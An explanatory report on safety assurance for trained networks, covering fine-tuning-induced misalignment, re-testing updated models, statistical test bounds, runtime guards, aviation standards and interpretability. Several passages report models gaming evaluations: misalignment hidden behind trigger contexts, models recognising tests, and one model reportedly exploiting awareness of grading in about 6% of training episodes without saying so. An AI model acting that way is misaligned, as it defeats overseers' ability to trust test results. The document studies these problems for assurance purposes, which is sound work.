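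Schreiber and Goldstein had some success with stopping training early. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the task performance. However, they counted a model as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of the version trained on secure code, and a test with 720 answers can miss a rare change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned.

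Nadaf tried to contain the effect inside the network. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model, Nadaf identified a small subspace of its activity that differed between reckless and cautious speakers, then blocked that subspace throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the behaviour in the training data, so a developer would have lost the intended update. The misaligned tendency also survived all three edits that Nadaf tried on the weights after training.

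The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is hard to interpret because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, their fine-tuning method could adjust only some parts of this model's unusual architecture. A different method might have had more effect.

More generally, a model can pass the standard tests and still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the instructions also told the model to answer in a Python template like those in the training data, the rate was 22.3%. They fine-tuned another version on recipes, and the fish recipes were poisonous. This version gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

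These results cast doubt on earlier reports of containment. The *Activation Oracles* models were also trained on a mixture, and the standard questions might not have triggered whatever misalignment remained. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the original study's control, the "security course" version of the insecure code, were misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

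Repairs need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to nearly normal scores by training it on 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a smaller model recover even faster, with 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the team made the lengths similar.

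### Evidence for a new version

The simplest way to keep old evidence valid is to freeze the weights. The US aviation regulator's first approvals will be for networks that nobody updates after deployment. The drawback of freezing is that roads, medicines and users' habits change while the network stays the same.

If the weights do change, the safest course is to evaluate the whole network again. Engineers can reuse the hazard list, the requirements and the test inputs after checking that they still fit, because these concern the task. They have to replace the results, which concern the old weights. The fishing example also suggests adding tests that resemble the new training data, since the engineers who wrote the old tests could not have anticipated that data.

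Engineers can reduce this work by comparing the two versions on the same inputs. For any input, the new version can fail only if the old one failed too or the new one has introduced a failure. Therefore

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(old succeeds and new fails)

Suppose the old detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Engineers run both versions on 30,000 independent and representative images of pedestrians and find none that only the new version misses. They can then be 95% confident that the new version adds fewer than about one miss per 10,000 pedestrians, so it misses at most about 1.1 in 1,000. This lets them reuse the old evidence without assuming anything about the network's internal structure, and they need to inspect by hand only the images on which the versions disagree.

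As with the joint failures of two detectors, ruling out very rare new misses with this method would take millions of images. With a language model, someone also has to judge whether a different answer is worse, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

Comparing only the overall scores would be much weaker, because fixed errors can hide new ones. If the old version is right on 9,500 of 10,000 inputs and the new one on 9,600, the update may have fixed 300 errors and introduced 200. Averages over kinds of behaviour can also hide differences. Domingues and colleagues found many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight usual questions, but in 68% of these pairs the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

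Regulators can also approve a plan for changes before anyone makes them. A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve such plans, called predetermined change control plans, for medical devices. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a tool that finds tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as before in images from the old scanners. If the retrained tool meets the plan's conditions, the maker can release it without a new application. Such a plan doesn't require the effects of retraining to stay local, but its tests have to be broad enough to catch any that spread.

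AI developers need a rule for when a new version requires fresh evaluation. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, since revised, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. In OpenAI's proposal of September 2026, the trigger for new safety documents is instead the kind of training, reinforcement learning. A threshold based on the amount of training makes sense for dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with scale. But it would miss emergent misalignment, which can come from training on only 6,000 examples. A sensible rule would require at least a comparison with the previous version after any change to the weights, and a full evaluation if the two differ unexpectedly.

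### When a supplier changes the model

Many companies build products on a language model that a supplier runs. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so a company can't assume its customers are using the system it assessed.

An update that improves a model can still cause harm. Sculley and colleagues describe systems that adapt to a flaw in their input and then fail when someone corrects the flaw. Suppose a model exaggerates how urgent patients' symptoms are, and a clinic compensates by alerting a nurse only at scores above 80. If the supplier corrects the exaggeration, a real emergency might score 75, and the nurse would get no alert.

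The clinic can protect itself by requesting a fixed version where the supplier offers one. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, used the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the clinic should test the replacement before that happens. It could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, but it would then have to maintain the model.

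If neither is possible, the clinic can ask the model the same questions every day and investigate when the scores shift. The questions should include cases close to the alert threshold, where a small change matters most. The clinic may detect a change by the supplier this way, but unchanged answers to a few hundred questions are weak evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour is the same.

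## Testing and guarding the network as a single component

Many safety arguments about trained networks treat the network as one closed component. Engineers measure how often it goes wrong and build a system around it that limits the harm when it does. They can do this without seeing inside the network, as when a clinic uses a supplier's model and sees only its answers. However, the measurements alone support only modest claims.

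### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of passing n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which is 5% when pn is about 3. After n demands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

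| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians (SMIRK's limit) | About 40 pedestrians |
| Fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 | 3,000 demands |
| Fails on fewer than one demand in a million | 3 million demands |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last row is the target for catastrophic failures in airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure, about 115,000 years, because they start from a billion hours of testing. But after a billion hours without a failure, the chance of another billion without one is only about even. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the 115,000 years to a little over a century.

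The formula counts independent demands. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 600 in a minute, but if they all show the same pedestrian crossing the road, they amount to little more than one demand. The tests also have to be a random sample of what the system will meet in use, and someone has to judge every result correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often have another AI system label their training images, because there are too many for people to label. If testers did the same, a pedestrian whom both systems missed would count as a success.

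Choosing among several networks can also make a test result misleading. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and tests them all on the same 3,000 images. Each network has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. If the team picks that one and reports a miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the claim is wrong, because the network is no better than the others and got its perfect score by luck. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that developers who evaluate several models on the same test data must control the process carefully.

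If the engineers fixed the number of tests in advance, one failure raises the bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n. But developers usually respond to a failure by retraining, and they then have to restart the test count for the new network, except for whatever results they can carry over by comparing the two versions.

### Confidence from before the tests

Regulators approve airliners without hundreds of thousands of years of testing because they have other grounds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to combine those grounds with test results, called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers first examine how people designed and built the system, and estimate the probability c that it contains no faults. If it has none, it will never fail. If it has some, it fails at an unknown rate p. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is

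[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Since nobody knows p, the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. If m is ten times n, the worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 4n hours. Such a fault would probably cause no failures in n hours of testing but at least one in the next 10n hours of use.

| Confidence beforehand that there are no faults | Minimum probability of 10n more hours without failure |
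|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| None | No guarantee |

This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that, given 95% prior confidence, n failure-free hours can justify expecting about 10n more. Without that confidence, the estimated chance of avoiding failure is even for the next n hours, but only about one in 11 for the next 10n.

In the worst case, nearly all of the assurance existed before the tests began. An engineer who is 95% sure that a system has no faults is already at least 95% sure that no fault will make it fail. So an argument that seems to rest on testing may depend heavily on an examination of the design.

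It is hard to estimate c for a trained network. SMIRK's developers already know that their recogniser makes errors, so their confidence that it makes none should be zero. They could instead estimate their confidence that it never makes a particular dangerous error. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, like those in the ACAS Xu prototype, a formal proof could justify high confidence, leaving doubts mainly about the specification and the proof tool.

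For larger networks, engineers might point to a careful development process such as AMLAS. Its stages remove many known causes of error, but completing them doesn't establish how likely the finished network is to be free of dangerous errors. Engineers could estimate that probability from a long service record covering many similar networks, but they would need to argue that the next network belonged in the same group. It may be most practical to apply the method to a simple device that limits what the network can do, since engineers can examine its design in the usual way.

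### Building up evidence in service

A manufacturer can put a system into service before it has evidence for a billion hours of operation, and collect more as the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. They suggest that a new aircraft system might run for only about 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in use. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would support that first year, and ten copies could complete the testing in six weeks. If the year passes without a dangerous failure, its 100,000 hours support the next million, and so on.

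Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when engineers begin with justified confidence in the system, but points out that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and only falls afterwards.

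Their reply works for a conventional system that engineers have examined thoroughly. If nobody can justify a value of c for a network, there is no good estimate showing that the first year's risk is tolerable, and the early users are in effect part of the test.

The United States has slightly more than ten fatal car accidents per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 cars averaging 30 miles per hour, day and night, could cover that in a little over a year. But the public may expect self-driving cars to be much safer than that. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that a tenfold improvement "is nowhere near good enough". Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take the same fleet more than a century.

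Experience in service also reveals faults that engineers can repair. Aviation authorities require airlines to report incidents and can order repairs or ground a whole fleet, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Repairing a network by retraining it is less predictable than correcting a line of code.

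### When use stops resembling the tests

The bound of 3/n applies only to the mix of demands in the tests. Consider a detector that misses everyone in a wheelchair and nobody else. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the detector misses one in 1,000. If the car then drives past a hospital where one pedestrian in 50 uses a wheelchair, the miss rate there is 20 times as high.

Cima and colleagues' report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Daedalean treats it as a basic condition of any performance guarantee that inputs follow the distribution the developers identified. EASA therefore expects a system to detect inputs from outside its operational design domain and handle them safely. Detection can be fairly easy when the input is a few numbers, since ordinary software can compare a speed or a distance with a limit. It is much harder for images,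 because no single pixel value marks the start of a snowstorm. Developers may therefore need a second trained component to recognise unusual images, and they then have to test that component too.

Hostile users break the sampling premise in a different way, because they look for failures on purpose. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in a million. Someone who automatically sends a million varied prompts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such answer, and can then reuse the prompt that produced it or publish it. A failure rate measured on ordinary users gives very little information about this risk.

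Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, is an early example. In less than a day, hostile users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby say the company should have anticipated this by considering how people might behave badly in a similar setting.

Developers can hire people to attack a model before release. But these attacks are not a random sample of future attacks, so engineers cannot put the number of attacks into the formula. A thousand failed attempts by people with little time may be weaker evidence of safety than ten failed attempts by an expert. Inability arguments have the same weakness when the testers are less capable than a real attacker.

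### Guards outside the network

A guard checks or limits a network's outputs while the system is running, so engineers don't have to predict what the network will do with every possible input. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach for trained networks and compare it with how engineers already handle bought-in software of uncertain quality.

One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A network flies it, and a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft gets too close to the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. To give this some numbers, let the aircraft fly at 30 metres per second and take up to five seconds to turn back, and let the measured position be wrong by up to 10 metres. The guard must then act at least

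30 × 5 + 10 = 160 metres

from the boundary. The permitted region is called a safe envelope, and the calculation is the same however the network chooses its route.

Before engineers can claim credit for the guard in a safety case, they need evidence that staying inside the boundary is safe and that the position reading doesn't depend on the network. The guard must also take over in time, and turning back must be safe, which it may not be if another aircraft is following. The network must not be able to switch the guard off or send commands around it. Engineers can meet this condition with the kind of partition that separates a car's music player from its brake controller. The safety argument therefore still depends on identifiable parts and limits on how they interact, but only outside the network.

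A guard simple enough for engineers to believe that it has no faults at all can earn a lot of credit. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard "possibly perfect". Say that the network gives a dangerous command on one demand in 1,000, and the engineers put the probability that the guard has any fault at 1%. The system can fail only if the network gives a dangerous command and the guard is faulty, so

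P(system fails) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Multiplying two failure rates would be wrong here, because the network and the guard might fail on the same difficult demands. But whether the guard contains a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so this multiplication is sound as long as the two estimates are themselves unrelated. If the same mistaken requirement misled the people who made both estimates, both could be too low.

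A similar principle applies to AI tools used to develop or maintain aircraft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk.

### A braking guard has to see the road

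The aircraft guard needs only a position and a map, but a braking guard also needs information about what is in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a *local model*, which represents the objects around a system, and a *domain model*, which represents how they move. The domain model of a braking guard can be simple physics, such as the formula for a car's stopping distance, but the local model is much harder to get right.

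If the guard uses the list of objects from the car's main detector, it will miss any pedestrian the detector missed. It will correctly calculate from the list that the road is clear and do nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published designs, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which check a car's planned actions against the same local model used to plan them. The single-network brake has no list of objects to share, so its guard would need its own view of the road.

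A radar with conventional software could provide a guard, but it may detect that something is ahead without being able to tell what it is. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency system detects an unidentified obstacle and brakes hard. If a car passes 10,000 harmless objects for every real emergency, and the guard wrongly brakes for one in 1,000 of them, it will make ten unnecessary emergency stops for each necessary one. SMIRK's developers regarded unnecessary braking as potentially fatal, so a guard against missed pedestrians can create a second hazard.

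The engineers could add another guard that blocks any brake command unless the radar confirms an obstacle, but then the car would not brake for anyone the radar missed. A guard that could correctly overrule the network both when it brakes and when it doesn't could decide when to brake by itself, and the car would hardly need the network. Guards are most useful when checking an action is much easier than choosing it, as with the aircraft and its boundary.

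Emergency braking also addresses only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing automatic brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions. A guard acting at the last second arguably doesn't need to know how the danger arose, because it can do little besides brake or swerve. Having few options makes the response simpler, but the guard still has to notice the danger and choose the right response in time.

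### Several layers and narrower conditions

Nuclear plants use layers of protection, called defence in depth. The ordinary control system runs the plant. If conditions start to leave a safe range, a limitation system corrects them while the plant keeps operating. If that fails, a shutdown system shuts the plant down. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, which engineers examine most strictly. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

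Bloomfield and Rushby propose something similar for self-driving cars. The middle layer would use a different perception network and drive more cautiously. It might treat every object as an obstacle and keep a safe distance from it, without classifying it as a box or a child. In the earlier example, it could have changed lanes well before the emergency brake had to act.

Suppose the main network gets the car into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the middle layer resolves nine in ten of these situations. The emergency brake then has to act once in 10,000 hours. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is once in 27 years instead of once in less than three. If the middle layer turned out to resolve only eight in ten, the brake would have to act twice as often, but a safety argument that relied on the brake could still hold. This is a sensible way to use a component that engineers can't fully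 assure.

The table compares some of the arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

| Arrangement | Assurance for the system | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network alone | None strong enough for high-risk use | Nothing else catches its errors |
| Conventional guard that uses the network's list of objects | Little better | The guard cannot react to a missing object |
| Two different perception networks feeding one list, plus a conventional guard | Weak | Both networks may miss the same object |
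| Conventional backup with its own sensors | Potentially strong for the hazards it covers | Emergency stops may be frequent and abrupt |
| The previous two arrangements combined | Potentially strong for the hazards the backup covers | More complex, but with fewer emergency stops |

Engineers can make all of these arrangements easier to justify by narrowing the operational design domain. An automated shuttle bus on its own fenced track may not need to recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing driving into *micro-ODDs*, each with its own guard. In slow traffic, a radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and slow the car early. Another component would have to recognise which conditions applied, and a mistake would activate the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task might be simple enough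 for conventional software.

Monitoring can also show that a safety argument is failing before anyone is hurt. A car maker might claim that its cars stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or broken. If the whole fleet does, something may be wrong with the design or the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call such measurements *safety performance indicators*.

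Developers can also put guards around language models, and these are easiest to justify when the model has a narrow job. A program that answers questions about medicines has no reason to discuss chemical weapons, so its developers can block that subject. The fixed dose limit described earlier is another such guard. But no simple calculation can decide whether a paragraph of medical advice is misleading. A guard that does this has to interpret language, which usually means using another trained model. That second model needs evidence of its own, which is the same difficulty as with the braking guard.

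### One constituent, at the lower levels

Civil aviation has gone further than most industries in turning this outside view into rules. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Existing certification assumes that people design software so that others can understand and audit it, and that its source code traces back to functional requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, states both assumptions and acknowledges that a trained model breaks them.

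The draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a *machine learning constituent*, which is "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". In a camera-based detector, for example, the constituent could include the network and the software that prepares each image for it. Engineers set requirements for the constituent, as they would for any other component, and control its data, training and testing. The rest of the system keeps its conventional design and standards.

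The first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also excludes any use above design assurance level (DAL) C.

The standard is also late. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. As of late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE doesn't expect to publish the accompanying guidance on use cases until June 2027.

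In its 2024 concept paper, EASA initially excludes assurance levels A and B because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives lack accepted methods. It also forbids developers from lowering the level of any item inside a constituent, although engineers in conventional avionics can sometimes justify a lower level for one part because other, independent parts contain its failures. EASA allows different constituents in the same system to have different levels, since engineers can identify the boundaries between them.

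EASA's paper also explains that safety analysts usually assign random failure rates only to hardware, and rely on a disciplined development process to make software errors sufficiently unlikely. For a machine learning constituent, however, EASA wants performance measurements that give a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure occurs, which tests of conventional code do not have to provide.

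Testing can plausibly do that at the lower levels. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate level D with about one failure in 1,000 hours and level C with about one in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, one system could produce the evidence for level D in about four months of continuous, failure-free operation, and 1,000 copies could produce the evidence for level C in the same time. The limit in the draft standard is therefore close to the point where testing alone becomes impractical, although EASA gives different reasons for its own limit.

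### The Collins cruise adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of a general standard. The best-documented one is a Collins Aerospace program that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that requires much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose it partly because the stakes are low. The program is at level D, and the pilot can reject any recommendation.

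Collins first submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document. The network was not treated more leniently for being a small part of a larger software system. Cofer, who co-wrote this account, works for Collins.

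The case is a useful precedent for a well-defined advisory task, but a weak one for perception. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can presumably run that algorithm on any test input to get the expected answer. No comparable algorithm exists for deciding whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. The pilot also acts as a guard, but that protection depends on the pilot's attention and judgement. EASA warns in its 2026 conference paper that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role and suitable training.

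According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft joint standard pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished network. The agency wants evidence of the deployed network's accuracy and expected error, and of how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. It also wants developers to show that their data cover all valid inputs. Engineers can gather most of this evidence without assigning a purpose to any neuron. A good development process still matters because it helps justify the claim that the test data are accurate and representative.

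### What EASA has proposed since

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulations for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had published neither its responses to the comments nor the second proposal.

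Approvals have also taken longer than some expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues anticipated EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first application would likely be warning pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by detecting other aircraft. EASA's summary of its AI work for the September 2026 conference mentions no such approval.

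In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation". In some of these operations, the responsible person might be far away or not involved at all while the system is running. The Collins adviser relies on a pilot in the cockpit to reject bad recommendations. Without that pilot, developers would need an automatic guard that acts in time, or much stronger evidence that the network itself is safe.

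## Interpretability and modular training as substitutes for a design

To get stronger evidence about a network itself, engineers would have to look inside it. They could try to recover from a finished network the structure that a design would have given them, or impose some structure while training it. Safety researchers have wanted to do the first for years. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers and concluded that industry badly needed networks whose workings people could interpret. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) developed a detailed argument about reliability but left interpretability as an "undeveloped goal", a box in the diagram with no argument beneath it.

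### Finding features and tracing circuits

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept. They then try to work out the circuits through which these features combine to produce an output.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic for an 18-layer language model. They trained a more readable substitute for some of the model's components, with up to 10 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at a time. In one test, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The team's graph showed a main path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activated features for saying its first letter, and these activated a feature for saying "DAG".

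A graph like this is a hypothesis, so the team tested it by strengthening or suppressing a feature and checking whether other features and the output changed as expected from the graph. The results generally matched the graphs, with some deviations.

The substitute accounts for only part of the model's behaviour. When the team ran it in place of the original components, its most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match might be better on easier text. To study a single prompt, the team added corrections that made the outputs agree exactly, but nobody has explained what the corrections represent. They also simplified the graphs, which typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the behaviour explained by a fifth. The graphs show what information the model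 moved from one word to another, but not why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, calls such graphs "hypotheses about computation, not direct readouts of the model's source code".

### What a safety argument needs from an explanation

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for judging explanations of this kind. Several of these tests correspond to things a safety argument would need.

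The explanation has to be complete, leaving out nothing that matters for safety. One of the survey's measures is the share of the network's activity that remains unexplained:

unexplained share = (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activity)

An explanation can leave little variance unexplained and still miss a dangerous mechanism. Suppose that a signal in the network is +1 or −1 on ordinary inputs, equally often, and the explanation predicts it perfectly. On one input in 10,000, an unknown mechanism that the explanation misses entirely adds 5 to the signal. The average squared error is 25/10,000 = 0.0025 and the variance is about 1, so only about 0.25% of the variance is unexplained. Yet the missed mechanism might be what stops the car from braking.

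The explanation also has to be faithful. It must describe how the network actually reaches its answer, as another computation might give the same answers on the test inputs. Barez and colleagues recommend checking this in two directions:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part removed / normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only that part working / normal performance)

If a braking network relies on the outline of a person, suppressing the features for that outline should stop it from braking, and those features alone should be nearly enough to make it brake.

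Explanations need to be stable because engineers want to reuse them. The survey suggests repeating the analysis with different random starting points and reworded inputs, then reporting which findings hold each time. A safety engineer would also repeat it on new versions of the network, because if retraining moves a feature, a monitor for the old pattern may stop working without anyone noticing.

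Finally, someone has to connect the explanation to a hazard. The survey's procedure begins with a behaviour the researcher chooses, so a hazard analysis has to identify which dangerous behaviours to study. For example, knowing how a model forms acronyms doesn't help an engineer who is worried about wrong doses of medicine.

### When a network compensates for a missing part

The necessity test can seriously understate a part's importance, because networks often keep working when researchers remove a part that normally matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads, components that move information between words, contribute heavily to producing the name. The model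 normally scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Because eight other heads compensate for the loss, removing all three changes that margin by only 0.28, which gives the three a necessity score of at most 0.11.

In a fault tree, the main heads and their backups would sit under an AND gate, so removing one head at a time can't reveal which combination of heads causes a failure. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have far more.

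Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component as long as the main part is working. Their method measures each component's effect with and without the main part and identifies components that matter more without it. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to the known circuit reduced a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. An analyst also has to specify which main part to remove.

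Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether the backups are dormant at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The team weakened the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured how much other components then contributed to the right answer. Within the normal range of activity, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

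E = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal (1 is normal, 0 is none and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer), while b and γ are constants for each component. Suppose b = 1 and γ = −3. The component normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it pushes against the right answer. With the core signal gone, it contributes +1. A researcher who compared only these two states might think a backup had switched on, but the component had been responding to the core in the same way all along. Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable response of this kind, and 52 of those opposed the core.

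The two teams disagree about the mechanism, and both could be right about different components. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads they could test on the task with names. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image network too, and shows that it depends on what the missing part computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

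Under either account, seeing little change after removing a part is weak evidence that the part was unimportant. Engineers also cannot count the compensation as designed redundancy in a safety argument, because nobody specified when it should work and it might fail on the same inputs as the part it replaces.

### Interpretability in release decisions

AI developers already use these methods before releasing models, mainly to investigate particular worries. One worry is that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests, in which case the 3/n bound would not hold in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measured the effect on its behaviour in tests, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave.

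Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity on a large scale in reinforcement learning records and studied the representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarizes these methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "rootkit/backdoor". These labels are much closer to hazards than "biomedicine" or "humanities". But a feature for backdoors could be active both when a model writes a backdoor and when it warns a user about one, so researchers still have to establish what the model is doing when the feature is active.

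The clearest benefit of interpretability is that it can reveal things a model doesn't put into words. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that in some coding environments about 24% of training episodes contained signs that the model knew it was being graded. The model almost never mentioned this, so the signs were visible only through interpretability tools. In about 6% of episodes, the model actively exploited the knowledge, which affected how it presented its work but not the code itself. These percentages depend on how often the tools miss or falsely report such awareness, and engineers would need those error rates before using the figures in a safety case.

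### Building structure in during training

Developers don't have to wait for structure to appear by itself. The table lists four ways to impose some of it.

| Method | What developers do | Design properties it can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained modules | Train a network for each task and connect the networks through declared signals | Identifiable parts, specified parts, confined interaction and local change, all between modules | Whether modules fail together, and what each contains |
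| Enforced concepts | Train chosen internal signals to represent concepts such as "head" or "leg" | Partly specified internal signals | Whether the output depends on those signals |
| Mixture of experts | Let a trained router choose which blocks of weights process each token | Visible boundaries between blocks | What each block is for |
| Confined capabilities | Let certain training examples change only chosen weights | A part that people can identify and delete | Whether other weights learn the same ability |

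Separately trained modules have the strongest support, because engineers can handle part of the problem with ordinary engineering methods. SMIRK's recogniser and the TaxiNet system both have a trained network with a declared output, and engineers could write requirements for each. This advantage can disappear if developers later train the modules together. Suppose the planner in the braking system reacts 0.2 seconds late, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 3.9 metres. Joint training could correct the late braking by making the detector report every distance 3.9 metres too short. The detector's "distance" output would then be wrong, and a car that used the same detector with a better planner would brake too early. Engineers therefore have to test the interface again after joint training, or keep the modules' weights fixed.

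Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, wanted to create such signals inside a single network. The two researchers, who worked at the car supplier Continental, proposed listing the concepts that a task needs and finding a direction in the network's activity for each. If a concept was missing or weak, developers would train the network further with an added penalty:

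total loss = task loss + α × concept loss

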